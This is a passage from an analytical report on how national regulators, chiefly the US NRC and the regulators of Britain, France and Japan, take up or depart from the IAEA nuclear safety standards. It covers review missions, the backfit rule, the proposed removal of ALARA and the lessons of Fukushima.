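Lithuania's May 2026 mission found no significant departures from the standards, according to Lrytas' *Lietuvoje viešėję TATENA ekspertai reikšmingų branduolinės ir radiacinės saugos pažeidimų nenustatė* (2026), a Lithuanian news report. But the experts concluded that the authorities should ensure that every radiation source has a risk category under the transport regulations, and that the nuclear regulator, VATESI, should consider ways of regularly testing emergency response functions against criteria set in advance. Under the IAEA's rule on wording, the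 first finding is a recommendation and the second is a suggestion. VATESI's *Report of the IRRS mission to Lithuania published* (2026) announced the full report on 20 July. A follow-up visit would normally take place between 2028 and 2030.

Some recommendations are for the government rather than the regulator. A team that visited Bulgaria found that the country's regulatory system would perform better with a national safety policy and strategy in line with the standards, according to the Bulgarian Nuclear Regulatory Agency's *IAEA mission says Bulgaria is committed to a high level of nuclear*. Requirement 1 of GSR Part 1 covers such a policy. GSR Part 1 is the IAEA volume on the legal and regulatory framework and the main benchmark for these missions.

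The 2010 mission to the United States is older, but its findings can be traced through to completion. Twenty experts reviewed how the NRC regulates power reactors and made 2 recommendations and 20 suggestions. Both recommendations concerned the NRC's management system, the policies and procedures it uses to run its own work. Requirement 19 of GSR Part 1 now covers this subject. The experts recommended that the NRC describe its main and supporting processes and document how they fit together. They also recommended that it produce process maps so that it could periodically review how well the whole system worked.

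The NRC drew up an action plan, and five experts returned in 2014. They closed the first recommendation and left the second open. Gavrilas reported that the NRC completed the second on 29 June 2018, about eight years after the original mission. The NRC had sent the IAEA its final update in 2016, so the evidence of completion is the NRC's own account. Neither recommendation was about the design or condition of a reactor. Better process maps may help a regulator notice its own mistakes, but closing the recommendations did not show whether any plant had become safer.

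### How many findings do states close?

A follow-up mission normally takes place two to four years after the first. The team marks each finding as open, closed, or closed because the state has made enough progress for the team to trust it to finish the remaining work. Spain's follow-up closed 12 recommendations and 20 suggestions from 2018, and Nuclear Engineering International's *Spain advances nuclear safety framework* indicates that some of them were in the last category.

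The table gives the results for three countries. The British figures come from World Nuclear News' *UK strengthens nuclear regulation, IAEA mission finds* and the Belgian ones from a news item carried by Energy Jobline (2026).

| Country | Missions | Recommendations closed | Suggestions closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States (power reactors only) | 2010 and 2014 | 1 of 2 | 19 of 20 |
| United Kingdom | 2019 and 2024 | 19 of 24 | 10 of 19 |
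| Belgium | 2023 and 2026 | 8 of 17 | 14 of 15 |

Together, the three countries closed 28 of 43 recommendations (65%) and 43 of 54 suggestions (80%). These are rich countries with experienced regulators, so the rates may well differ elsewhere. Recommendations might take longer to close because some need a new law or more money, an explanation that fits Belgium's results but not Britain's.

Follow-up teams can also add findings, and the team in Britain made four new recommendations and two new suggestions. It noted that some regulators' work had suffered because they could not recruit and retain specialists and inspectors, and it recommended pay reform where necessary. Comparing British regulations with the IAEA text would not have revealed this problem.

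The IAEA presented a review of the findings from its 2006–2010 missions at a workshop in Washington in 2011. For a workshop in Moscow in 2014, it prepared two reports on the findings from missions up to 2013, one on countries with operating nuclear power plants and one on radiation safety. These studies predate the current edition of GSR Part 1 and most of the follow-up visits mentioned here.

More recent pooled figures exist for INSARR, a similar IAEA service for research reactors. IAEA's *Highlights of INSARR missions 2010–2020* reports 29 missions in 19 countries, which produced 497 recommendations. IAEA's *Safety improvements found after follow-up INSARR missions (2010-2020)* reports that, by the time of follow-up visits, operators had implemented about 90% of the recommendations or made significant progress on them. That figure combines finished and unfinished work, and it covers only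 reactors that had a follow-up, whose operators may have been the most willing to act.

### Long intervals between missions

The IAEA carried out more than eighty IRRS missions between 2006 and 2016, including follow-ups, according to IAEA's *IRRS Worldwide*. The guidelines recommend a new mission every ten years, and the EU's nuclear safety directive requires member states to invite an international review of their regulatory systems at least that often. France was the first country to complete two IRRS cycles, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA commends commitments of member states*. Britain's missions in 2006, 2009 and 2013 each covered only some of the subjects. Its first full-scope mission, in 2019, covered fifteen regulatory bodies, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA completes first full-scope IRRS mission to the UK* (2019).

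Some of the largest nuclear countries outside the EU have waited longer between reviews. Russia had a mission in 2009 and an IAEA follow-up in November 2013. Rostechnadzor expects the next full mission in the last quarter of 2026, thirteen years after the follow-up. China had its first mission in 2010 and a follow-up in 2016. Between that follow-up and its latest mission, the number of operating reactors in China grew from 32 to 59, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

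The United States has had no IRRS mission since 2014, and has never had one that covered its regulation of medical sources, fuel factories or waste. In 2024 the NRC staff proposed a mission on these subjects, which the NRC calls radioactive materials. They argued that an independent review could identify possible improvements and raise public confidence. They weighed these benefits against the cost and the diversion of experienced staff from a growing workload. Nearly all the foreign regulators they consulted had found a later mission at least as demanding as the first.

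Many American states regulate radioactive materials themselves under agreements with the NRC. The board of their organisation advised against taking part because it thought preparing for a mission would unduly burden the states. One NRC commissioner wanted to go further than the staff and, in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-24-0076* (Hanson, 2025), voted for a full-scope mission. He argued that it would support American influence and confidence in American exports, and pointed out that China was about to host one.

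The Commission chose the materials mission in November 2025 and told its staff to wait three years before requesting it, according to a memorandum by Safford. With the usual preparation time, the visit would come in about 2030 or 2031. The Commission left open when a team might next review reactor regulation. The NRC is revising its rules under the presidential order of May 2025, so the findings of 2010 and 2014 are becoming a poor guide to how closely American reactor rules match the IAEA standards.

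### OSART missions to power plants

Unlike an IRRS mission, which reviews the regulator and the government, an Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) reviews the operator of a nuclear power plant. It compares the plant's staff, programmes and working methods with the IAEA standards and good international practice, according to IAEA's *OSART mission highlights 2016–2018*. States can also request a visit while a plant is under construction.

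In January 2025, for example, an OSART team spent two and a half weeks at two units of the Novovoronezh plant in Russia (IAEA, 2025). The previous mission there, in 2015, reviewed a different unit. These visits are not regulatory inspections and do not attempt to judge a plant's overall safety, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews*. They also reveal little about national law, because an operator may follow an IAEA standard that its regulator has never adopted.

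### Mission reports as evidence of uptake

IRRS reports are some of the best available evidence on uptake, because one part of the mission compares national regulations and guides with the IAEA texts. A recommendation in a report means that foreign regulators concluded the state did not fully meet a named requirement at that time. The absence of a recommendation is weaker evidence that the state met a requirement, because a team has two weeks to examine a whole regulatory system and relies heavily on documents that the host has selected and often translated.

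The host can also influence how reviewers see a departure from the standards. The NRC staff planned to write "issue papers" on topics including periodic safety reviews, explaining where American rules differ from the IAEA's and how they still achieve the same purpose. The papers would save time and prevent misunderstandings, but the reviewers would read the NRC's defence of each difference before examining the difference themselves.

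The reviewers are also peers, who may be reluctant to embarrass a fellow regulator whose staff could later review their own agency. Drawing teams from many countries reduces this risk somewhat. The regulators who reviewed China came from seventeen countries, including Russia, the United States and Pakistan, and would have found it hard to agree on a favour to the host. The British finding on pay also suggests that teams are willing to raise awkward subjects. The teams visit only countries that invite them, and a host can keep an unfavourable report from the public, which is a bigger problem for anyone measuring uptake worldwide.

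Counting recommendations is a poor way to compare countries. Britain received 24 and the United States two, but the mission to Britain covered fifteen regulatory bodies, while the mission to the United States covered only the NRC's regulation of power reactors. According to the IAEA guidelines, the number of findings does not measure one regulator's performance against another's.

Closed findings are also hard to interpret. Follow-up teams use the edition of the standards that applied at the first mission, even if the IAEA has since revised it, so a state can close every finding without having adopted the current text. A closed finding does not prove that the mission caused the change either, because many gaps are already in the host's own action plan when the team arrives. The report is supposed to acknowledge this.

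A mission to the IAEA itself illustrates the difference between closing a finding and improving safety. World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time* describes a review by ten experts of the Agency's internal regulator for its own work with radiation. According to the IAEA, the experts wanted the regulator to formally adopt a process for making regulations and guides, including how often to review the guides. The Agency can close that finding by adopting a procedure. Finding out whether its staff were better protected as a result would require comparing radiation doses, incidents and inspection results before and after the change, which a follow-up mission is not designed to do.

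## What established regulators adopt and what they leave out

The US Atomic Energy Commission published radiation protection rules in January 1957, six months before the IAEA's Statute came into force. Other countries that built reactors early also wrote their own rules before a full set of international standards existed. Their regulators now use the IAEA standards mainly to check and supplement those rules.

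Replacing the older rules would be expensive even if the new ones were no stricter. A plant's licence, safety analysis, operating procedures and staff training all refer to the national rules, so a change of wording can mean checking thousands of pages. Operators or campaign groups may also challenge the change in court, with an operator arguing that a new demand costs too much or a campaign group arguing that the new rule is weaker than the old one.

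A national rule that differs from an IAEA standard may be equivalent, weaker or stricter. An equivalent rule reaches the same level of safety by other means, which the standards allow. For workers' radiation doses, the EU's limits are stricter than the IAEA's, while the American limit, which allows 50 millisieverts (mSv) every year, is weaker.

### IAEA standards in American reactor rules

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) follows the IAEA more closely on transport packages, which cross borders, than on reactors. For reactors, it uses the standards mostly in its regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways of meeting NRC rules. NRC staff consider the relevant IAEA standards when they write or revise a guide, and many guides name the ones they considered. An American operator can therefore follow advice partly based on IAEA standards with no duty to consult the IAEA text.

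The best-known omission is the ten-yearly periodic safety review, which the NRC does not require. The NRC licenses a reactor for 40 years and can renew the licence for 20 years at a time. It argues that continuous inspection, its programmes for studying operating experience, and its review of ageing at renewal serve the same purpose. The ten-year interval comes from an IAEA guide, not a requirement, so the NRC can reasonably claim equivalence. Neither of the two recommendations from the 2010 review mission to the United States concerned the lack of periodic reviews.

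The claim is less convincing for natural hazards. In July 2011 an NRC task force on the Fukushima accident recommended that plants reconfirm their earthquake and flood hazards every ten years. In March 2012 the NRC told operators to re-evaluate both hazards once, using current methods, and at many sites the new flood estimates exceeded those in the original design. Continuous oversight had not revealed these differences. The NRC still decided not to require operators to reconfirm the hazards every ten years, and instead set up a process for its own staff to monitor new information about them.

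### The backfit rule

A "backfit" is a new or changed requirement that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) imposes on a plant it has already licensed. Under the backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109, the NRC must normally show that the change would substantially increase overall protection and that this increase justifies the cost. It does not have to show this if the change is necessary to bring a plant into compliance with existing rules or to ensure "adequate protection" of the public, which is the legal minimum.

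The exception for adequate protection resulted from a lawsuit. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, challenged the 1985 version of the rule, and in 1987 a federal appeals court struck it down because it could have allowed the NRC to weigh costs even when setting the legal minimum. The NRC added the exception when it reissued the rule in 1988, and the court upheld the new version the next year.

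If the IAEA tightens a design requirement, the NRC can apply the change to future reactors fairly easily. To apply it to existing reactors, the NRC would have to show either that the change passes the cost test or that the plants had been inadequately protected all along, which a regulator is reluctant to say.

After Fukushima, NRC staff proposed filters for the vents of about thirty American reactors with containment designs similar to Fukushima's, so that operators could relieve pressure in an accident while releasing less radioactive material. The benefits the staff could quantify did not cover the cost, and the staff relied partly on qualitative arguments, such as the uncertainty of the estimates. The commissioners required stronger vents but in 2015 ended work on a rule that could have required filters. Several European countries had fitted filters years earlier.

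The test keeps regulators from spending large sums on negligible gains, but it depends on estimates of very rare accidents, which are the least reliable part of the calculation. It is also one-sided, because the rule requires the NRC to justify a stricter demand on an existing plant but not a relaxation that operators can choose not to adopt.

The cost test is also compatible with the Vienna Declaration, which calls only for "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements at existing plants. NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) addresses the Declaration's principles as well as the articles of the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The United States opposed a binding version of the objective in 2015, but it can claim alignment with the principle on existing plants without amending the backfit rule.

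The NRC completed that report in August 2025. In July 2026, it proposed the largest change to its radiation rules in a generation. Other governments could not question the proposal at the Review Meeting, which had taken place in April. The next regular meeting is due in about 2029.

### Executive Order 14300

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which requires the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. Section 5(b) told the agency to reconsider two foundations of radiation protection. One is the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that every dose carries some risk. The other is the principle that operators should keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when they are below the legal limits. The order also asked the NRC to consider "determinate" limits, under which an operator would generally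 need only to stay below a fixed dose.

The NRC responded in July 2026 with a proposed rule, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*. The rule keeps the linear model because the agency found no alternative with enough scientific support. The agency also rejected purely determinate limits for cancer risk. According to one analysis it cites, any threshold for these effects would be no higher than 10 mSv, far below the annual limit for workers. But the proposal removes ALARA from nearly all the NRC's regulations.

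The table compares the proposal with GSR Part 3, the IAEA's requirements on radiation protection.

| Subject | GSR Part 3 | Present US rule | Proposed US rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worker, whole body | Average of 20 mSv a year over five years, and no more than 50 mSv in any year | 50 mSv a year | 50 mSv a year, with extensions to 100 mSv if the five-year total stays within 250 mSv |
| Worker, lens of the eye | Average of 20 mSv a year over five years, and no more than 50 mSv in any year | 150 mSv a year | 150 mSv a year |
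| Member of the public | 1 mSv a year; more in a single year only if the five-year average stays within 1 mSv | 1 mSv a year; up to 5 mSv with NRC approval | 1 mSv a year; more with NRC approval, and no fixed ceiling |
| Doses below the limits | As low as reasonably achievable, taking economic and social factors into account | ALARA | Set protective measures as doses rise |
| Constraint on radioactive releases | National authorities decide | 0.1 mSv a year for releases to air | 0.25 mSv a year |

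### Dose limits

The American limit for workers was weaker than the IAEA's long before the executive order. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) lowered its recommended average to 20 mSv a year around 1990, but the NRC declined to adopt that figure in its 1991 rule, citing its regulatory experience. Its staff later tried to bring the rules closer to the ICRP's 2007 recommendations, but in 2012 the commissioners refused to let them develop a basis for a lower worker limit. In 2014, most commenters on the remaining plans doubted that the safety benefits justified the cost, and the NRC abandoned the work in December 2016.

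The proposed extension would widen the gap in any single year. A worker who received 10 mSv in each of the past four years and 20 mSv so far this year would have a total of 60 mSv, under the five-year allowance of 250 mSv. The employer could therefore authorise another 80 mSv, bringing this year's dose to 100 mSv, double the IAEA's maximum for one year. The five-year total of 140 mSv would also exceed the IAEA's limit of 100 mSv. The employer would have to approve the extension in writing beforehand and inform the worker of the risks. Minors and women who have declared a pregnancy could not take part.

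Few workers may ever receive such a dose. A procedure for "planned special exposures" already permits up to twice the annual limit in exceptional cases, and no licensee has used it since 1991. According to the NRC, workers' doses rarely approach even a small fraction of the limits. But the agency attributes these low doses largely to practices based on ALARA, the principle it now wants to remove. It also designed the new procedure to be less burdensome so that employers would use it.

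The NRC's ordinary dose limit for the public is the same as the IAEA's, and the proposal would not change it. Operators can currently apply for a higher limit of up to 5 mSv a year, and the proposal would remove that ceiling. Applicants would still have to show a need and explain why the higher limit was safe, and the NRC expects to reserve most approvals for short periods or small populations. GSR Part 3 is stricter about exceptions because it requires a higher dose in one year to be offset by lower doses in other years.

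The higher constraint on releases relaxes the American rule but is consistent with the IAEA's, which leaves the figure to national authorities. The NRC estimates that a person exposed at the higher constraint for 70 years would have an added risk of fatal cancer of about 0.09%, compared with 0.04% under the present figure and a baseline risk of about 20%. Pappas (2026) nevertheless noted in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that people living near nuclear facilities could receive higher doses than they do now.

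### Can a regulator drop ALARA and still meet the standard?

Requirement 11 of GSR Part 3 obliges regulators to establish and enforce requirements for "optimisation", the IAEA's term for keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable. The NRC maintains that its replacement for optimisation, a "graded approach to dose management", meets this requirement and therefore also satisfies Article 15 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

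Under the graded approach, duties apply above set doses. An employer must already train workers who are likely to receive more than 1 mSv a year, and must normally monitor individual doses above 5 mSv. Further guidance would let an operator compare the cost of a protective measure with the dose it avoids, for example at $5,200 per person-rem. One person-rem is 10 mSv to one person, or 1 mSv to each of ten people. If shielding cost $50,000 and avoided 8 person-rem, its benefit would be valued at $41,600, so the operator could decline to install it.

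This calculation is a form of optimisation, and it is clearer than a general instruction to be reasonable. The NRC bases its case on experience, having found that operators differ widely in what they will spend to avoid a given dose and generally spend well above its own figure. In its view, inspectors and operators had come to treat any available reduction as compulsory. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, similarly said in Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) that people disagree about what is reasonable. Companies may have their own reasons to keep doses low, so the high spending does not prove that the rule was at fault. As recently as 2021, when it rejected petitions to abolish ALARA, the NRC said that the principle required only reasonable measures.

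The proposal defines the graded approach as a way of giving reasonable assurance that doses stay within the limit. Article 15 requires both that exposure be kept as low as reasonably achievable and that each person's dose stay within national limits. The graded approach clearly serves the second duty but may not fulfil the first. Under the planned guidance, for instance, an operator that expected public doses below 0.25 mSv a year could skip the cost comparison. It would then have no clear duty to consider halving a dose of 0.2 mSv, even if it could do so cheaply.

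The NRC's claim to meet Requirement 11 is therefore plausible for higher doses, where operators would weigh costs and benefits, and weak for lower ones. Much depends on guidance that the NRC plans to issue after the rule and that operators need not follow. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Texas Public Radio that companies would lose their incentive to maintain protective practices. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expects no major change at existing large reactors and sees the main benefit in the design of new, smaller ones (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*). The NRC estimates savings of about $10.5 million a year for industry and regulators together, which is little for a change affecting every American licensee, though it did not quantify all the benefits.

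### Where the American proposals stand

The NRC released the radiation proposal and another on reactor licensing, oversight and siting on 1 July 2026, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). The comment period ended on 31 August. Texas Public Radio reported that the change could take effect early in 2027, and the American Institute of Physics reported that final rules were due in November. The NRC had apparently not adopted the radiation rule by early November. The Department of Energy, which regulates its own reactors and some run by contractors, has already removed ALARA from its regulations.

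The NRC is further along with some other changes under the order. On 3 November it published a final rule on contested licensing hearings (The National Law Review, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). Another final rule lets applicants use evidence from government demonstration reactors (ExecutiveGov, *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*). The NRC has also proposed letting people hold larger quantities of some radioactive materials without a specific licence (The National Law Review, *NRC Proposes Expanding Exemptions from Materials Licensing*, 2026).

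| Subject | Latest step by early November 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Radiation protection, including ALARA | Proposed; comments closed on 31 August |
| Reactor licensing, oversight and siting | Proposed in July |
| Transport packages | Proposed; comments closed on 26 August |
| Exemptions from materials licensing | Direct final rule and matching proposal published on 5 October; comments closed on 4 November |
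| Evidence from demonstration reactors | Final rule approved in October |
| Contested licensing hearings | Final rule published; applies to proceedings announced from 3 December |

### The United Kingdom's principles

Nieh compared ALARA to a rule that motorists must drive as slowly as reasonably achievable, whatever the speed limit. British safety law has worked roughly this way for half a century. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", and the duty covers nuclear plants as well as factories and farms. An operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost, time and trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

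Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses its Safety Assessment Principles to judge whether an operator has done enough to ensure safety. The principles are guidance for inspectors, and operators have no legal duty to follow them as such. ONR benchmarks them against the IAEA standards and revised them in 2014 to take account of the Fukushima accident. An IAEA requirement can therefore influence a British decision without appearing in British regulations.

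The principles also contain numbers that the IAEA does not supply. They give the legal limit of 1 mSv a year, and an objective of 0.02 mSv, for the dose that a person outside the site receives from normal operation. Below the objective, ONR's inspectors need not normally press for further reductions, although the operator's legal duty continues. This gives inspectors a stopping point, which the NRC says ALARA lacks. A government taskforce still concluded in 2025 that British nuclear regulation had become too averse to risk and often led to disproportionate costs.

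Every British nuclear site licence requires periodic safety reviews, which operators normally carry out every ten years, but old plants do not have to match new designs. The IAEA wrote its design requirements mainly for water-cooled reactors, most of which have a separate containment building. Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors do not have one, and their operators rely instead on thick concrete pressure vessels and on the reactors heating up slowly after a fault. Deciding whether these features are fully equivalent to a containment building requires a technical judgement about each plant, and comparing the texts is not enough.

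### France's ten-yearly reviews

France has gone further than the IAEA guide recommends. A 2006 law made safety reviews compulsory every ten years, and the French regulator uses them to demand improvements as well as to check compliance. When France's 32 oldest operating reactors approached forty years of service, the regulator asked the utility EDF to bring them closer to the safety level of the EPR, the newest French design. In February 2021 the regulator set the conditions for running them for another ten years, including measures to contain a molten core.

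A single state-owned company, EDF, runs all of France's power reactors and built them in a few standard series, so it can design an improvement once and install it many times. American companies own reactors of many different designs, so the same requirement would cost them more per plant. This partly explains why the two countries weigh upgrades so differently.

### Japan before the accident

Before 2011, Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The IAEA's 2015 report on the Fukushima Daiichi accident found that Japanese rules fell short of international practice in several important areas, including periodic safety reviews, the reassessment of hazards and the management of severe accidents.

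Japan had many of the elements the IAEA recommended, but in a weaker form. Operators carried out ten-yearly reviews, but the rules did not require them to reassess external hazards such as tsunamis against new evidence. Since 1992 the authorities had left measures against severe accidents, in which the reactor core melts, largely up to the operators. The regulator had no clear legal power to make an existing plant meet a newer standard.

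Foreign regulators on an IAEA review mission noticed some of this in June 2007. They observed that Japan had no legal requirements on accidents more severe than those in the plants' design, and advised the regulator to develop a more systematic approach. They considered the regulator effectively independent, and suggested only that the law could express this more clearly. Japan did not host a follow-up mission before the accident. The mission was right about severe accidents, but it accepted an arrangement for the regulator's independence that later proved to be a serious weakness.

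### Reforms and the 2016 mission

In 2012 Japan replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission outside the industry ministry. An amended law made severe-accident measures compulsory and gave the regulator power to apply new standards to existing plants. The regulator's July 2013 requirements, which every reactor had to meet before restarting, cover tsunamis, long losses of power and filtered vents for Fukushima-type reactors.

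The regulator has used this power at considerable cost to operators. In March 2020 the utility Kyushu Electric had to shut down a reactor at its Sendai plant because it missed the deadline for building a backup facility against terrorist attacks. Under the American backfit rule, the NRC would first have had to show that the benefits of such a requirement justified its costs, or that it was necessary for adequate protection.

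A second IAEA mission, in January 2016, made 13 recommendations and 13 suggestions. It credited Japan with quickly building the lessons of the accident into its rules, but found inspections too rigid and called for a change in the law to give inspectors more freedom. Parliament amended the law in 2017, and a new inspection system began in April 2020. Japan by then had stricter technical rules than many other countries, and enforcement had become the main weakness.

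### Would full uptake have prevented the accident?

Following the IAEA standards more closely would arguably have made the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi less severe. The standards then in force called for operators to reassess hazards during a plant's life and to prepare for severe accidents. A thorough review in the 2000s would have examined whether the plant could withstand a larger tsunami. Its owner, TEPCO, was working with an estimated tsunami height of about 6 metres, but the company's own trial calculation in 2008 gave more than 15 metres, close to the height of the 2011 tsunami. Even modest precautions, such as watertight rooms for electrical equipment or a backup generator on higher ground, might have preserved some cooling.

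The IAEA standards did not specify a tsunami height. TEPCO doubted the assumptions behind its own tsunami calculation and referred the question to a committee of engineers. A regulator that had copied every IAEA requirement would still have had to overrule TEPCO and order expensive work based on disputed science. In 2006 the Japanese regulator had told operators to recheck their plants against new earthquake guidelines, which also covered tsunamis, but the recheck at Fukushima was still incomplete in March 2011.

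Other plants on the same coast survived under the same national rules, and their operators' decisions made more difference than the text of those rules. Onagawa, which was closer to the earthquake's epicentre, stood on higher ground because its owner had allowed for a larger tsunami when building it. At Tokai, the operator had recently raised a wall around its seawater pumps after the local prefecture published a new hazard estimate, and the wall kept enough pumps working to cool the reactor.

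The standards also had gaps. In 2015 the IAEA amended them to give more weight to hazards beyond the design basis and to accidents at several reactors on one site, both of which were central to the Fukushima accident. Full uptake would probably have made the accident less likely, and better preparation for a core melt could have reduced the radioactive release. Anyone who claims that full uptake would have prevented the accident must also assume that the regulator would have been willing to act on an uncertain estimate against the wishes of Japan's largest utility.

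## Why states adopt standards that do not bind them

No treaty makes the IAEA's reactor standards binding, and a large nuclear country such as the United States can leave out parts of them without penalty. Regulators in many countries use them anyway. There are several possible reasons, and each implies a different pattern of which states adopt which rules.

| Possible reason | What one would expect if it matters most |
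| --- | --- |
| Lack of national expertise | New programmes copy the text closely, while countries with many specialists write their own |
| Conditions set by aid agencies, reactor vendors or lenders | Uptake follows the money and stops at the edge of the assisted project |
| Access to trade | Rules for goods that cross borders match the standards better than rules for plants |
| Reputation among peers | States adopt most where foreign regulators will look |
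| Fear that an accident abroad will harm the industry at home | Countries with reactors press others to adopt, especially after an accident |
| Low cost to sovereignty | States accept a text as advice but refuse the same text as a legal duty |
| Participation in drafting | States that helped write the text adopt it quickly and change little at home |

Some countries fit almost every row. The United Arab Emirates, for example, began with few specialists of its own, bought its reactors from South Korea, and now presents its alignment with the standards to other regulators at Review Meetings. Its record alone cannot show which reason mattered. Countries to which only some of the reasons apply are more useful for answering that question.

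### Packages and reactors under one regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates both transport packages and reactors, and has ample expertise in each. It follows the IAEA more closely on packages than on reactors. It proposed the IAEA's solar heating figures for packages, but has never required reactor safety reviews every ten years. Even on packages, it departs from SSR-6 more readily for domestic cargo.

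The United States adopts the IAEA's standards for transport packages more readily than its standards for reactors. Trade explains this better than fear of an accident or concern for reputation, because packages, unlike operating reactors, cross borders. Fear of an accident would favor the reactor standards, since a reactor accident could do far more damage than a leaking package. Concern for reputation would also favor them, since other governments question the United States about its reactors at every Review Meeting.

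Treaties also make most of the international transport rules binding, so some of the difference could be due to law. But most of the countries in Pope's survey were using the maritime code long before it became mandatory, so law cannot be the whole reason.

Following the rules is less certain to get cargo accepted than the treaties suggest, because carriers and ports also refuse compliant shipments. World Nuclear News' *Multinational effort to tackle denial and delay of shipments of radioactive material* describes such refusals as "an everyday occurrence all over the world". The incentive to comply remains, because a compliant package is still much more likely to be accepted than a non-compliant one.

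### Expertise and the cost of writing rules

China and the Netherlands both rely on IAEA standards, although their officials could have written original rules. China has 59 operating reactors and many nuclear engineers, but its transport standard follows SSR-6 with only a few technical deviations. The Netherlands has regulated a power plant since 1973, and its regulator recently deleted many of its own design rules because the IAEA standards covered them. The UAE could instead have imported another country's rules, since the first head of its regulator, William Travers, had been a senior NRC official.

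Saving work is a better explanation for why these countries adopted the standards than a lack of knowledge. Writing a rule, defending it and keeping it up to date takes about as much work for one reactor as for sixty, so a small programme has more to gain from borrowing. Countries that started early, such as the United States, had already done that work.

Regulators need more expertise to apply the standards than to adopt them. A shortage of specialists may therefore make a state more likely to adopt the standards but less able to apply them.

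### Aid, vendors and lenders

The Agency's assistance contracts make the standards binding on the projects it supports. This obligation does not explain why the United States and Britain, which have not signed the standard contract, use the standards in their guidance, or why the Netherlands applies them to a power plant that it regulates itself.

Reactor vendors are in a stronger position to insist on international safety commitments, because a buyer depends on them for decades. But the dates in the Dutch government's treaty database show no rule that buyers must join the Convention on Nuclear Safety before construction begins. The UAE joined in July 2009, five months before it chose its South Korean vendor. Egypt signed in 1994 but ratified only in September 2023, more than a year after the Russian company Rosatom had started building Egypt's first nuclear power plant. Russia completed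 and fuelled Iran's reactor at Bushehr, although Iran has never joined. Vendors may still spread the standards through their designs and contracts, which these dates do not capture.

Suppliers can make non-binding recommendations binding on the states that buy from them. The IAEA's recommendations on physical protection are not binding, but ElBaradei and colleagues noted in 1995 that a number of states used bilateral nuclear cooperation agreements to require that they be applied. A buyer that accepts such a clause has a legal duty to its supplier, though not to the IAEA, to follow the recommendations.

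Lenders have had less opportunity to encourage states to adopt the standards. The World Bank refused to finance nuclear power for decades, until it changed its policy in June 2025, so it had no reactor loans to attach conditions to.

Conditions had their clearest effect when the European Union expanded eastwards. Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria agreed to close eight Soviet-designed reactors in order to join, and had closed them all by the end of 2009. Under the Convention, a state "should" plan to close a plant it cannot make safe enough. Unlike IAEA assistance, EU membership was valuable enough to persuade governments to give up working power stations.

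### Reputation, foreign accidents and authorship

Regulators that expect a foreign review team assess themselves first and plan how to fill the gaps, which suggests that they care what their peers think. The effect is uneven. The parties that sent no report for the 2026 Review Meeting knew that the public Summary Report would name them, but they have no nuclear power plants, so their regulators had little reputation to lose in a discussion about reactors. At the other extreme, the NRC proposed dropping ALARA knowing that it would have to explain the change at the next Review Meeting. Peer opinion seems to matter most to regulators that have plants to discuss and a government that leaves technical decisions to them.

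The nuclear industry has good reason to fear accidents abroad. After Fukushima, Germany shut eight reactors within months and decided to close the rest, although no German plant had suffered an accident. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994) describes the same fear among American utilities after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The utilities set up a body to inspect one another's plants because a serious accident at any plant could ruin them all.

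This fear explains why countries with reactors lend experts for review missions and press others to submit reports. It explains less well why they adopt the standards themselves, because they can help make foreign reactors safer without changing their own rules. In 2015 the United States and Russia both had large nuclear industries to protect from another foreign accident, yet they opposed an amendment that would have covered old reactors everywhere, including their own. Countries without plants, such as Singapore, favoured stronger rules even though they had no industry to protect.

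Participation in drafting explains some apparent adoption in Western Europe, where regulators promoted their own reference levels at the IAEA. When such a country "adopts" the resulting text, it may only be recording what it already does. But far more states use SSR-6 than proposed changes to its latest edition. Countries that help draft a standard can also be slow to adopt it, as the NRC's long delays with SSR-6 show.

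### When governments prefer soft law

In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2000) measure legal arrangements on three scales. Obligation is how firmly a rule binds, precision is how clearly it defines the required conduct, and delegation is how much authority states give to a court or other body to interpret and apply it. Hard law scores high on all three. An arrangement becomes softer as it weakens on any of them, so even a binding text can be soft law.

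By this measure, the IAEA standards are fairly soft because they create no general obligation, though many of them are precise. The Convention is also fairly soft, because its obligations are loosely worded and it gives no court the power to enforce them. International transport law is harder than either because it combines binding treaties with exact limits, although states leave most enforcement to national inspectors.

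Abbott and Snidal argue that soft law is often a deliberate choice, not merely a failed attempt at hard law. It is quicker to negotiate and lets governments learn before they commit. It also reduces "sovereignty costs", which range from accepting an unwelcome rule to letting an outside body make decisions that a government regards as its own.

The dispute over the Swiss amendment suggests that states accept standards more readily when they are not binding. The parties to the Convention had accepted similar wording with "should" three years before they failed to agree on it with "shall". Their expertise, trade and fear of accidents had hardly changed in the meantime, so the difference in legal form is the most likely explanation. The cost of upgrades was also part of the objection, but it mattered more once the text could oblige states to pay for them.

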